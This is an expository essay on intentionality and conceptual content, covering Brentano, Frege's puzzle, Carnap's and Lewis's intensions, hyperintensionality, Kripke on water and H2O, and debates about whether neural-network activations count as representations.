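# Intentionality, Content and Extension: What Concepts Are About, in Minds and in Machines

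## Intentionality, concepts and representations in machines

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, or of representing something. A belief that horses eat grass has this property because it is about horses and grass. A wish for rain and a memory of a dead grandmother have it too. A stone does not, and neither does a stomach, although a stomach does useful work. Philosophers have argued since the late nineteenth century about what gives a mental state its object. Much of the argument concerns concepts, the components of beliefs, wishes and other thoughts. A concept applies to certain things and represents them in a certain way, and it is hard to explain how these two facts are related. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face a version of the same difficulty, since they describe the networks' internal states as representations and want to know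 what those states represent.

### Brentano's thesis

The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano wanted to establish psychology as a science of its own, so he needed a criterion to separate its subject matter from that of physics. He proposed that "every mental phenomenon includes something as object within itself". In judgment something is affirmed or denied, and in love something is loved. He thought nothing physical has an object in this way. He called this feature the "intentional inexistence" of an object, a phrase he borrowed from medieval philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* divides the passage into three claims: mental states are directed at things other than themselves; the things they are directed at have intentional inexistence; and all mental states, and only mental states, have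 intentionality. Philosophers usually call the third claim Brentano's thesis.

Many readers have misunderstood Brentano's term "inexistence". Segal's survey, *Intentionality*, presents Brentano as chiefly worried about how anyone can think of a unicorn. Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, argues that the 1874 text has nothing to do with that problem. The prefix means "in", so the object exists in the mental act, whether it is a colour, a sound or another mental act. Brentano held that science studies only appearances, so the objects he was describing were appearances too, and he had no need to ask which of them also existed outside the mind. The wording of the passage supports Crane's reading.

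Brentano discussed objects that don't exist in 1911, in an appendix to a partial reissue of the book. He observed that if one house is larger than another, both houses must exist. But if someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist, while "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". He concluded that thinking of a thing may only resemble a relation to it, and suggested the word "quasi-relational". Crane thinks this was a clear change of mind, but scholars have disputed whether Brentano's view changed between the original book and the reissue, according to the PhilPapers bibliography page *Brentano*.

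The 1911 observation is the one that still causes trouble, as two travellers in Segal's survey show. Spike wants to go to Paris, believes that the train is the best way, and takes it there. He seems to end up in Paris partly because his desire was about Paris. Angel has heard of a fabulously rich South American city named El Argentino, which does not exist. He believes that the way there starts with a ship to Mexico, so he boards one and ends up in Mexico. The explanation of why he boarded the ship has the same form as the explanation of why Spike boarded the train, and it seems no worse. Spike's case makes intentionality look like a real relation between a mind and a thing, but Angel's suggests that a mind can have intentionality even when the thing it is about does not exist.

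### Intention and intensionality

"Intentionality" is often confused with "intention", which in everyday use means a plan or resolve to do something. Intending to buy a horse has intentionality because it is a mental state about a horse. Fearing or remembering a horse also has intentionality, though neither involves a plan.

Intensionality, with an s, is a logical feature of sentences. A sentence is extensional if replacing a name in it with another name for the same thing can never turn it from true to false. Otherwise, it is intensional. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, so if "Hesperus shines" is true, "Phosphorus shines" must be true as well. But suppose Ava believes that Hesperus is shining and thinks "Phosphorus" names another planet, one she cannot see. Then "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is true and "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false,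 so the report of her belief is intensional. Such reports also don't imply that the things the beliefs are about exist. "John believes that angels have wings" can be true even if there are no angels.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed in 1957 to use these failures of substitution as a test for sentences that report intentional states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has counterexamples in both directions. Anyone who saw the French writer Romain Gary thereby saw Ajar, even if they had never heard that name, because "Ajar" was another name for Gary. So substitution can work in a report of seeing, though seeing looks like a clear case of a mental state with an object. (One can reply that seeing in this thin sense is not intentional, which saves part of the test but is somewhat implausible.) In the other direction, it can be a law of nature that all Ps are Q without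 being a law that all Ps are R, even if everything that is Q happens also to be R. Here substitution fails in a sentence that does not report a mental state. Crane also objects that Brentano's thesis was about phenomena, not verbs or sentences, and that later philosophers, including W.V. Quine, took the linguistic version from Chisholm and credited it to Brentano. Failure of substitution is still a useful sign that someone thinks of one thing in two ways, but it does not define intentionality.

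### Concept, vehicle, content and extension

Suppose a woman looks over a gate and thinks that the horse in the field is lame. Her thought includes the concept HORSE, written in capitals to distinguish it from the word and the animal. Philosophers call the physical state that does the representing, presumably a pattern of neural activity, the vehicle. The content is what the vehicle represents, which here is horses or the property of being a horse. On many accounts the content also includes the way she thinks of them, though this is disputed. Vehicle and content have quite different properties. For example, the neural pattern is inside her head, but the horses it represents are not.

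The extension of HORSE is the set of things to which the concept applies, namely all horses. When a mare on the other side of the world gives birth, HORSE has a new extension, because a set with an added member is a different set. The woman at the gate knows nothing about the foal. She thinks what she thought a minute earlier, draws the same conclusions from it and would pick out horses in the same way. The extension of her concept has changed without any change in what she has in mind, so an extension is not a list that a thinker consults. It depends on the concept's content and on how the world happens to be. Philosophers use "intension" for the function that gives a concept's extension in each way the world might have been.

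At dusk the woman may look over the same gate at a donkey and think that the horse has come back. Her thought is false because she has applied HORSE to something outside its extension. If HORSE applied to whatever triggered it, its extension would include the donkey, and she could never be wrong. Smoke means fire in the sense that spots mean measles, but if smoke occurs only where there is fire, it never indicates fire falsely. The word "fire", however, can be used in a lie or a false alarm. Many philosophers conclude that nothing represents unless it can misrepresent. Causal and teleological theories of content try to explain how a physical state could misrepresent.

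### Two views of what a concept is

Not all philosophers use "concept" for the item in the woman's head. In *The Ontology of Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2007) set out two main positions. On the Psychological View, concepts are mental representations, and beliefs and desires have them as constituents. The view's chief attraction is that it explains how a finite brain can think so many thoughts. If there are on average ten choices for each word in a twenty-word sentence, a speaker can understand 10^20 such sentences. The brain has only about 10^11 neurons, so nobody can have stored the corresponding thoughts one by one. A limited stock of representations that combine by rules could generate them. Such representations would have physical properties as well as contents, so a physical process could move from one to the next in a way that makes sense, much as a computer's circuits process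 symbols in a way that fits their meaning.

The Semantic View holds that concepts are abstract objects that exist outside any particular mind and make up the propositions people believe. The German logician Gottlob Frege called these objects senses. He used them to explain cases like that of George Orwell, whose real name was Eric Blair. A reasonable person can accept that George Orwell wrote *1984* but deny that Eric Blair did. Both names refer to the same man, so Frege attributed the difference to their senses, which include a mode of presentation, or way of thinking about the man. He did not think mental items could serve as senses, because they are private and two people could never share one.

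Margolis and Laurence answer that the argument about privacy confuses tokens with types. Two speakers cannot produce the same individual utterance of "snow is white", but they can both utter that sentence. In the same way, two people can have separate mental representations of a single type. Margolis and Laurence then consider a mixed position, in which mental representations express senses. They find it coherent but reject it because they think senses fail to explain modes of presentation, which philosophers introduced them to explain. One can adopt their vocabulary without accepting that claim. This report will therefore use "concept" for a mental representation and "sense" for the abstract item, leaving open whether senses exist.

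### Original and derived intentionality

An obvious objection to Brentano's claim that only mental things have intentionality is that a map of Paris is about Paris, yet it is a sheet of paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an influential reply about sentences, which it traces to John Haugeland, John Searle and Jerry Fodor. On this view, sentences have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who use them. Likewise, a blue line on the map stands for the river because mapmakers and readers take it that way. Under a different convention, it could have stood for a road.

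The woman's belief that the horse is lame, by contrast, does not seem to need a reader to interpret her neural activity. If it did, the reader's own understanding would have to be explained by a second reader. Philosophers say that beliefs have original intentionality. Anyone who thinks the mind is physical must accept, contrary to Brentano, that some physical things have original intentionality, and must explain how they got it. Daniel Dennett rejects the sharp contrast. In his view, the intentionality of human minds is itself a product of natural selection, so calling it original exaggerates the difference between a person and an artefact.

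The distinction is pressing for machines. Readers can give meaning to text on a screen just as they do to a map, even if the program behind it chose the words at random. It is harder to say whether a language model's words refer to anything independently of how readers interpret them, or whether any state inside the model is about anything in its own right.

### What counts as a representation in a neural network

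A language model is a neural network that computes which token, a word or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. It looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token in its input and passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the ones it receives. The numbers that the network computes for a particular input are called its activations.

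A vector of *d* numbers specifies a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a direction is a line through that space. Suppose activations lie further along some direction *w* whenever the text concerns horses. We can measure how far an activation *h* lies along *w* by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, *w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d*. Researchers in early work on image classifiers thought that single units of a network might encode attributes such as red or vertical edge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that many now suspect larger networks represent each attribute as a direction spread over many units, with a great number of these directions almost at right angles to one another.

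Researchers have two common tools for finding such directions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations, such as whether a passage mentions a horse, so researchers must choose the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require this choice. It is an auxiliary network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers call each direction in the list a feature, and they often use the word more broadly for any direction they can interpret.

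Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" is an awkward term because it sometimes means a direction inside the model (a vehicle) and sometimes a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment (a content). They also note that sparse autoencoders yield more or fewer features, of finer or coarser grain, depending on the experimenter's choices. Nobody has a principled way to pick the right list of features. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be a single right list, and they would judge each one by how well it supports explanation and control.

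Engineers commonly call any pattern of activations between input and output a "representation". Philosophers ask for more, and Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the possible requirements into three levels in *Use and usability*. At the lowest level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it reliably varies with. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents excitement. The next level requires that the information bear on the system's goals, or that it be in a format from which a later stage could extract it. A successful probe is typical evidence for this. The highest level requires that the system use the state. In well-known experiments, monkeys judged the overall direction of a field of moving dots, and interventions on an area of visual cortex changed their judgements. A probe alone cannot show that a system uses a state, because a network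 may contain information that does not affect its output.

The lowest level also cannot account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. This person's visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, but its states vary with the positions of objects as reliably as anyone else's, so measuring the information in them would not reveal the error. Baker and colleagues think the levels suit different research projects and do not rank them. The lowest may be enough for an engineer who wants to compare two networks.

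*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) criticizes the Platonic Representation Hypothesis for drawing a conclusion at one level from evidence at another. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis in 2024, compared which inputs different models treat as similar. They found more agreement as models grew larger and better, and proposed that the models were converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren accept the label "representation" for the encodings being compared, but object that this agreement does not settle what any of the encodings is about. If a state responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light, it could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and never be wrong. The correlation fits both interpretations equally well. The same doubt applies to a direction that a probe has identified as the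 model's HORSE concept.

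## Extension, intension and concepts that apply to the same things

When a foal is born, the extension of HORSE changes, but the thinker's concept stays the same. Two different concepts can also have the same extension. The standard example comes from Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), where he writes that the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning".

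Quine was right to write "perhaps", because insects have a tube that pumps their blood, which biologists call a heart, but no kidneys. The example works better if "creature" covers only vertebrates. The argument needs only one pair of concepts that happen to apply to the same things, so it is simplest to suppose that Quine's two terms are such a pair.

### The argument from shared extension

1. CREATURE WITH A HEART and CREATURE WITH A KIDNEY have the same extension.
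2. If a concept's content were its extension, these two concepts would have the same content.
3. If two concepts have the same content, anyone who believes that a thing falls under one of them believes that it falls under the other.
4. Someone can believe that a frog has a heart without believing that it has a kidney.
5. Therefore, a concept's content is not its extension.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. A child who believes the frog has a heart seems to have no belief about its kidneys, because if she dissected it, the kidneys would surprise her and the heart would not. One could object that she does believe it has a kidney but does not recognize her belief when someone puts it in those words, though this is hard to accept here.

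One version of the argument doesn't mention beliefs. It is necessarily true that every creature with a heart has a heart, but not that every creature with a heart has a kidney, because animals might have evolved some other way to clean their blood. Quine would not have welcomed this version, since he thought "necessarily" needed explaining as much as "meaning" did. He also suspected that we could do without meanings as entities, even though meaning and extension differ. Anyone who thinks we need such entities has to say what sort of thing a content is.

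### Intensions as functions

In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), Rudolf Carnap gave each predicate both an extension and an intension, and took the intension to be the property the predicate expresses. Two predicates have the same intension if the semantic rules of the language alone guarantee that they apply to the same individuals. Carnap used state-descriptions to make "guarantee" exact. A state-description contains, for every simple sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation, and so describes one complete way the world might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* treats these as an early form of possible worlds, and adds that Carnap let intensions be identified with functions or sets built from state-descriptions where that was useful.

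In *General Semantics*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1970) made this option a definition. A meaning has to determine how an extension depends on the facts, and a function specifies how one thing depends on another. So the intension of a common noun is a function that takes a possible world, and details such as the time and the speaker, and returns a set of things. For "heart" and "kidney", the world is the only input that affects the extension.

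Suppose there are just three possible worlds and four animals: a mare, a frog, a jellyfish and a sponge. In *w*₂ the frog gets rid of waste through its skin and has no kidneys. In *w*₃ the jellyfish has kidneys but still no heart.

| World | Creatures with a heart | Creatures with a kidney |
|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ (actual) | mare, frog | mare, frog |
| *w*₂ | mare, frog | mare |
| *w*₃ | mare, frog | mare, frog, jellyfish |

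Call the two functions *H* and *K*. At the actual world *H*(*w*₁) = *K*(*w*₁), which is the first premise of the argument. But functions are identical only if they give the same value for every argument, and *H*(*w*₂) ≠ *K*(*w*₂), so the two concepts have different intensions. Even this small model shows how little an extension settles. Four animals form 2⁴ = 16 possible sets. An intension that returns the mare and the frog at *w*₁ can return any of the 16 at each of the other two worlds, so 16 × 16 = 256 intensions share that one actual extension. (Researchers face a similar gap when two properties coincide throughout a network's training data.)

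The functions also account for the fourth premise. In 1962 the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed, roughly, that people believe whatever is true in all the worlds their beliefs leave open. Suppose the child has not ruled out any of the three worlds. The frog has a heart in all of them, so she believes it has a heart. It lacks kidneys in *w*₂, so she does not believe it has kidneys.

Intensions also help with concepts that happen to be empty. UNICORN and DRAGON apply to nothing, and there is only one empty set, so they have the same extension. If their extension were their content, a child afraid of dragons would be afraid of unicorns too. But if a unicorn is a horse-like animal with one horn, and a dragon is a winged reptile that breathes fire, some possible worlds contain one but not the other, so the two concepts have different intensions. Names need slightly different treatment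 because a name is supposed to pick out a single thing. Lewis leaves the intension of "Pegasus" undefined at our world instead of assigning it the empty set there.

### Concepts that agree in every world

A closed plane figure with straight sides has as many angles as sides, because each side runs from one corner to the next. The figure must be closed, since an open zigzag of three strokes has three sides but only two angles. Among closed straight-sided plane figures, TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL therefore apply to the same things in every possible world, which means they have the same intension.

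They still seem to be different concepts, since one involves angles and the other sides. The difference is clearer with larger numbers. Someone looking at a complicated floor plan could count its seventeen corners correctly but miscount its walls as eighteen. She would then believe that the figure has seventeen angles and deny that it has seventeen sides, although no possible figure has one property without the other.

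Concepts that could not apply to anything cause the same trouble. The intensions of ROUND SQUARE and LARGEST PRIME NUMBER both return the empty set at every world. Euclid's proof shows this for LARGEST PRIME NUMBER. If there were a largest prime, the product of all the primes, plus one, would have a prime factor that was not among them. The two concepts therefore have the same intension, but a student who has not met the proof might look for the largest prime number and would not look for a round square.

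For whole thoughts, the result is that all necessary truths have the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) compares "If Rome is in Italy, then Rome is in Italy" with Fermat's Last Theorem. Both are true in every world, so on Hintikka's account everyone believes both, including people who have never heard of Fermat. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. They call a difference between contents hyperintensional if the contents match in every possible world.

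Carnap and Lewis both recognized this. Carnap held that a sentence such as "John believes that it is raining" is neither extensional nor intensional, because replacing the embedded sentence with one that has the same intension can change whether the whole sentence is true. Lewis thought it "would be absurd to say that all tautologies have the same meaning", and called intensions "part of the way to meanings". So the five-line argument also works against intensions if the floor plan replaces the frog as the example.

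### Members, properties and modes of presentation

It made little difference earlier whether HORSE represents horses or the property of being a horse. The same choice matters a good deal for CREATURE WITH A HEART, because another concept can have the same extension.

Suppose a concept is about the things it applies to, so that CREATURE WITH A HEART is about every animal with a heart, including each mare and frog. This fits the way we check whether a thought is true, since we look at the animal and see whether the concept applies to it. But it also implies that CREATURE WITH A KIDNEY is about exactly the same things, and that UNICORN is about nothing.

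If the concept is about the property its members share, both problems go away. Having a heart is a different property from having a kidney, and UNICORN can be about a property that nothing has. TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL are harder, because philosophers disagree about what makes properties distinct. If a property is just a function from possible worlds to sets, then being triangular and being trilateral are the same property. The logician Edward Zalta has developed a theory on which they are distinct, and Lewis himself suggested in a 1986 book that properties might have enough internal structure to tell them apart.

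Another view is that TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL are about a single property, which people can think of by its angles or by its sides. On this view, a concept is about a property under a mode of presentation, and the two concepts differ in content only if content includes the way of thinking. This is attractive for shapes, but much less so for ROUND SQUARE and LARGEST PRIME NUMBER. These would have to be two ways of thinking about one impossible property, although one concerns shapes and the other numbers.

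The choice depends partly on what one wants to explain. To determine which thoughts are true, we need to know which things a concept applies to. To explain why the woman with the floor plan counted the walls again, we also need a way to distinguish concepts that apply to the same things. Philosophers disagree about whether this finer distinction is part of content.

### The case for coarse content

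According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that what a person believes is a set of possible worlds, and that there is only one necessary truth to believe. Someone who seems not to know a necessary truth is ignorant about language, because she does not realize that a certain sentence expresses it. On this view, a person who accepts "the field is triangular" and doubts "the field is trilateral" has one belief about the field and does not see that both sentences express it.

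That may be right for a person who has never met the word "trilateral". It is less convincing for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians understand the words and the grammar, but still don't know whether the conjecture is true. Stalnaker points out that a sentence can be so complex that its parts don't make clear which set of worlds it expresses. But this treats much of what we would normally call ignorance of mathematics as ignorance of what sentences mean. His account also requires sentences whose meaning people can fail to know. If a thinker has no words for the shapes, mental representations would have to take the place of sentences, and the difference between TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL would become a difference between vehicles.

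Lewis suggested another way to keep sets of worlds as the contents of beliefs. A person's beliefs may be divided into fragments that guide her on different occasions, so she can believe something in one frame of mind and its opposite in another. One fragment could guide the woman's answers about corners, and another her answers about walls. But within each fragment, she still believes every consequence of what she believes there. Critics reply that people often have all the premises in mind at once and still can't see what follows.

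The British philosopher Timothy Williamson attacks the evidence for fine distinctions in content. People accept "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" but reject "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze". "Furze" and "gorse" are synonyms for one shrub, so he concludes that the two sentences express the same proposition and that people's reactions are misleading. A theory that adds distinctions to match such reactions overfits, like a curve drawn through every error in the data. This is a good reason not to infer a difference in content whenever people accept one sentence and reject another. Williamson allows that his explanation of the reactions is a psychological hypothesis, and some critics claim that experiments have already refuted parts of it.

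A logical argument also supports coarse content. Suppose that *C* and *D* are distinct propositions true in exactly the same worlds. The negation of *C* is the proposition that is true in just the worlds where *C* is false. *D* is false in the same worlds, so *C* and *D* have the same negation. Negating that proposition gives a single result, which must be both *C* and *D*, so they are not distinct. Anyone who wants finer contents must deny that only one proposition is true exactly where *C* is false, and they then need a different account of what "not" means.

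### Contents with parts

The main alternative treats contents as having parts. In Carnap's own early version, two expressions are synonymous only if they are intensionally isomorphic, meaning they are built in the same way from parts with matching intensions. TRIANGULAR is built from HAVING, THREE and ANGLE, while TRILATERAL has SIDE in place of ANGLE. TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL have the same intension, but ANGLE and SIDE do not, because no angle is a side. ROUND SQUARE contains SQUARE and LARGEST PRIME NUMBER contains PRIME, so they differ even though nothing could fall under either. This explains the floor plan example well, since the woman counted angles and then sides, and her two beliefs differ only in whether they contain ANGLE or SIDE.

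Treating content as structured can also create too many distinctions. "It's windy and rainy" and "It's rainy and windy" seem to have the same content, but they would differ if content were an ordered list of parts. A less drastic proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two-component semantics, pairs the set of worlds with a topic. Reversing the two adjectives changes neither the worlds nor the topic. A thought about angles and a thought about sides can have different topics, although the theory gives no general rule for when topics differ.

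Neither proposal helps much when two concepts have no relevant parts. "Whistle-pig" is another name for the woodchuck, and a person can know that all woodchucks are woodchucks but have to learn from a zoologist that all woodchucks are whistle-pigs. If the parts of a content are the things and properties themselves, these two thoughts have the same parts in the same order. Nathan Salmon, who defends contents of this kind, adds "guises" under which people believe them, and his critics answer that guises are Frege's senses under another name. Using senses as the parts instead does not help if a sense is only a function from worlds to extensions, because WOODCHUCK and WHISTLE-PIG have the same function. The same difficulty arises for WATER and H2O if they are two concepts of one substance.

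## Water and H2O as two concepts of one substance

A pupil who has drunk water all her life knows that it is wet. In a chemistry lesson she learns that two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom can form a molecule, H2O, but she misses the remark that this is water. She knows that hydrogen and oxygen are gases at room temperature, and that hydrogen sulphide, with the similar formula H2S, is a gas too. So she doubts that H2O is wet. She is mistaken but not irrational. But if water and H2O are one substance, it is hard to say what she doubts, since she already knows that this substance is wet.

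### Frege's puzzle and his test

*Sense and Reference* (Frege, 1948), the English translation of an 1892 essay, raised the puzzle by comparing statements of the form *a* = *a* with statements of the form *a* = *b*. "Water is water" is trivial, but chemists did not agree that water is H2O until the nineteenth century. If both statements only relate a substance to itself, they should be equally informative.

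Frege once thought that identity statements were about signs, so that "water is H2O" would mean that "water" and "H2O" stand for the same thing. He gave this up because people can use any sign for anything. A statement about signs would report a convention, whereas chemists had discovered something about water. In his own example, the lines *a*, *b* and *c* join each corner of a triangle to the midpoint of the opposite side. The point where *a* and *b* cross is also the point where *b* and *c* cross, but this needs a proof because the two descriptions present the point in different ways. Frege concluded that an expression has a sense as well as a referent, the thing it stands for.

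He used a simple test to show that two thoughts are different. Someone who does not know that the morning star is the evening star might believe that the sun lights the morning star but deny that it lights the evening star. Philosophers usually state the test more generally, saying that two thoughts differ in content if a rational person who understands both could accept one without accepting the other. Margolis and Laurence quote a version for concepts by the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke. Roughly, two concepts are distinct if and only if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one.

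The pupil accepts that water is wet but does not accept that H2O is wet. She would learn something from "water is H2O" but not from "water is water". By either version of the test, WATER and H2O are different concepts. Stalnaker's reply about necessary truths is that the thinker is ignorant of what a sentence means. That reply is weak here, because the pupil knows what each part of the formula means and how the parts combine, and many people who use the formula correctly know less than that.

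The two concepts also remain distinct after someone learns that water is H2O. Gray, in *Cognitive Significance*, describes a woman, Brown, who believes that Bob Dylan is Robert Zimmerman but doesn't know that he comes from Minnesota. Suppose she hears and accepts "Dylan is a Minnesotan. But Dylan is not Zimmerman." She then has no reason to say that Zimmerman is a Minnesotan, though she would have said so if the first sentence had been "Zimmerman is a Minnesotan". In either case, she still believed when she heard the first sentence that both names belonged to one man, so she must have kept track of the name under which the information came. Similarly, a chemist who has known for years that water is H2O presumably still has two concepts, connected by a belief.

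### Kripke's claim and what it does to intensions

In lectures he gave in 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that "water is H2O" is a necessary truth, although people could discover it only by experience. He thought it would be wrong to describe a world where a different clear liquid fills the lakes as a world where water has another composition. We use "water" for a certain substance, even when we talk about what might have been. If that substance is H2O, the lakes in the imagined world contain something that only resembles water. Kripke called such a word a rigid designator, meaning that it picks out the same thing in every possible world where it picks out anything. The description "the liquid in the lakes" is not rigid, because it picks out a different liquid in the imagined world.

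If WATER and H2O are both rigid and both pick out the substance *s*, then the extension of each concept in any possible world is all the *s* in that world. The two concepts therefore have the same intension. The intensions of CREATURE WITH A HEART and CREATURE WITH A KIDNEY differed because a frog might have had a heart but no kidneys, whereas WATER and H2O have the same extension in every possible world.

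If Kripke is right, Hintikka's account gives the wrong result for the pupil. Water is wet in every world that her beliefs leave open. The water in those worlds is H2O, so the account implies that she already believes H2O is wet. The same problem arose with TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL, but there we could blame the thinker's limited reasoning. The woman who miscounted the walls could have worked out by reasoning alone that a figure has as many sides as angles, whereas the pupil needs evidence to know that water is H2O, however well she reasons.

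One could object to Kripke's claim that a cup of tea may contain a higher proportion of H2O than a bucket from a muddy river, yet people call only the contents of the bucket "water". Perhaps, then, the everyday concept is not simply a concept of H2O. Kripke's defenders can answer that his claim concerns the pure substance, and that everyday speakers ignore impurities in some cases but not others.

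Another response, two-dimensionalism, keeps intensions but gives each expression two of them. The philosopher David Chalmers has developed this view. The secondary intension of "water" is Kripke's function, which returns H2O at every world. The primary intension gives what "water" would stand for if a given world turned out to be the actual one. If the actual lakes turned out to contain some other compound, "water" would stand for that compound and "H2O" would not. "Water" and "H2O" therefore have different primary intensions, which fits the pupil's case because she has not ruled out such a world.

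The drawback is that a thinker must have some way to identify water before knowing its composition, perhaps as the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes and taps. Scott Soames, a critic of this approach, sees it as an attempt to revive the theory that names abbreviate descriptions, which Kripke had attacked. Primary intensions also don't separate TRIANGULAR from TRILATERAL, because reflection alone can rule out any world where they would apply to different things.

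### What makes the two concepts different

Any account of how WATER differs from H2O has to work for more than one person. A four-year-old knows that water comes out of the tap and that she can drink it, while a chemist knows why ice floats. Yet when the child says that the bath water is too hot, the chemist learns something about the bath, and both seem to have the concept WATER. An account that separates WATER from H2O by what goes on in a single mind may also separate the child's WATER from the chemist's.

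Different speakers can grasp the same Fregean sense, but the child and the chemist may not share one for "water". Frege compared the referent of a name to the moon seen through a telescope. He compared its sense to the image inside the telescope, which several observers can use, and a person's mental picture to the image on one observer's retina. A painter, a horseman and a zoologist may picture different things when they hear "Bucephalus", the name of Alexander the Great's horse, and still grasp the same sense. But the child and the chemist differ in what they know, not just in what they picture. In a footnote, Frege allows that speakers may attach different senses to "Aristotle". One may think of him as Plato's pupil and Alexander's teacher, another as Alexander's teacher who was born in Stagira. Frege tolerated this in everyday language as long as the referent stayed the same. If the chemist's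 sense for "water" includes its composition, the child has a different sense, and the two senses have only the substance itself in common.

Margolis and Laurence raise two further difficulties. The first is that a sense is an abstract object and cannot cause anything, so grasping it cannot be a causal relation, and nobody has given a good account of what else it could be. The second, which comes from Fodor, is that a sense exists outside the mind, so it should be possible to think of the same sense in two ways, just as we can think of the number two as the only even prime or as the sum of one and one. Frege's puzzle then arises again for senses. A defender might say that grasping a sense is just being able to draw certain inferences, which would rule out a second way of grasping it. But then the inferences seem to provide the explanation, and it is not clear what the abstract object adds.

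Fodor himself holds that WATER and H2O have the same content but are different mental representations. Unlike WATER, H2O is a complex representation, with HYDROGEN as a part. Nobody can think that H2O is wet without having the concept HYDROGEN, but people thought about water for thousands of years before anyone had that concept. Because the pupil has two representations, she can connect one with being wet without connecting the other. Carnap's structured meanings also separate the two concepts by their parts, but he counted the structure as part of the meaning.

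Two concepts of the same substance can lack any parts that would distinguish them. Shampoo labels often list water as "aqua", and a shopper who doesn't know this might form a simple concept, AQUA, for the ingredient. On Fodor's view, WATER and AQUA would still differ in form, much as two words differ in spelling. Margolis and Laurence call such differences "mental orthography".

The account seems to do well with the child and the chemist. Fodor held that causal relations between a concept and the world fix its content, so it doesn't matter that the chemist knows more. But on his account two people share a concept only if their representations also have the same form, and the philosopher Murat Aydede has objected that we cannot compare forms across people. For example, the shopper has both WATER and AQUA, and the child has one simple concept of the same stuff. Fodor can't explain why the child's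 concept matches the shopper's WATER and not her AQUA. The obvious explanation is that the child's concept and WATER are both connected with taps and thirst, but these connections belong to functional role, which Fodor excluded from the identity of a concept. The problem does not arise for H2O, because the child lacks the concept HYDROGEN and so cannot have a concept of that form.

On the third account, WATER and H2O are different concepts because they have different functional roles. WATER leads to thoughts about drinking and rain, and H2O to thoughts about atoms. The philosopher Ned Block argued for this kind of account with an example of two beliefs about himself that have different effects. If he believes "I am in danger of being run over", he will jump. He may not jump if he believes that Ned Block is in danger, since he might have forgotten that he is Ned Block.

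However, role is sometimes too coarse to distinguish two concepts. Margolis and Laurence imagine that Bob hears at a party about a political writer named Noam Chomsky. Later he hears about a linguistics writer named Noam Chomsky and assumes that this is another man. He then forgets everything except that each is a famous writer. His two concepts now support the same inferences. But he still thinks that the first Chomsky is not the second, and he would never think that the first is not the first, so by Frege's test he has two concepts. We seem to need to count vehicles to explain this.

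Идentifying concepts by their inferential role also separates them too finely in the case of the child and the chemist. If every inference helps determine which concept someone has, the two do not share the concept WATER, and the child gets a new concept whenever she learns something about water. If only some inferences do, we need a way to choose them, and Fodor argued that there is no principled one. We could require only that the roles be similar enough, but then having the same concept becomes a matter of degree.

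Margolis and Laurence think much of this dispute is about how to classify the same facts. Fodor can admit that concepts have functional roles and use them to explain behaviour, while denying that a concept's role makes it the concept it is. He and Block would then explain the pupil's doubt with the same three facts: what her concepts refer to, how many vehicles she has, and how each is connected to the rest of her thinking. This seems right about explaining behaviour, but it does not settle whether the pupil believes that H2O is wet.

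### The Millian reply

Millians, named after John Stuart Mill, hold that the meaning of a name is just the thing it stands for. If the same is true of words for substances, "water" and "H2O" have the same meaning. On this view, the pupil believes a single content, that this substance is wet, but doesn't recognize it when it is presented in a different way. Frege's test shows only that there are two ways of grasping this content.

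This denies Frege's assumption that a difference in what people accept reveals a difference in meaning. According to Gray, most recent work on the puzzle starts from Millianism, partly because of Kripke's and others' arguments about reference. If a word stands for something because of a chain of uses that leads back to it, a speaker may not know that two such chains end at the same thing. She could therefore understand two words with the same meaning and not realize that they have it. (The same idea lies behind thought experiments in which two people have the same psychology but think about different substances.)

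The Millian can easily account for the child and the chemist, since the contents of their thoughts about water depend on water and not on what each knows. But the Millian must accept that the pupil believes that H2O is wet, although she would sincerely deny it. Gray gives a similar case. Smith knew Robert Zimmerman as a child and does not know that he became Bob Dylan. Her friend Jones learns that Zimmerman is Dylan but still rejects "Smith believes that Robert Zimmerman is a musician", and most of us would too.

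Millians can reply that the sentence is true but conveys something false, namely that Smith would agree if someone put it to her in those words. Kripke's story of Pierre gives them some support. Pierre grows up in Paris and thinks the city he calls "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to London without realizing that it is the same city, and dislikes it. "Pierre thinks that London is pretty" sounds acceptable in a list of his opinions about capitals but not in a description of how he likes his new home. So our reactions to such reports depend on more than the names in them. But Gray notes that even philosophers used to separating what a sentence means from what it conveys often cannot hear the report about Smith as true.

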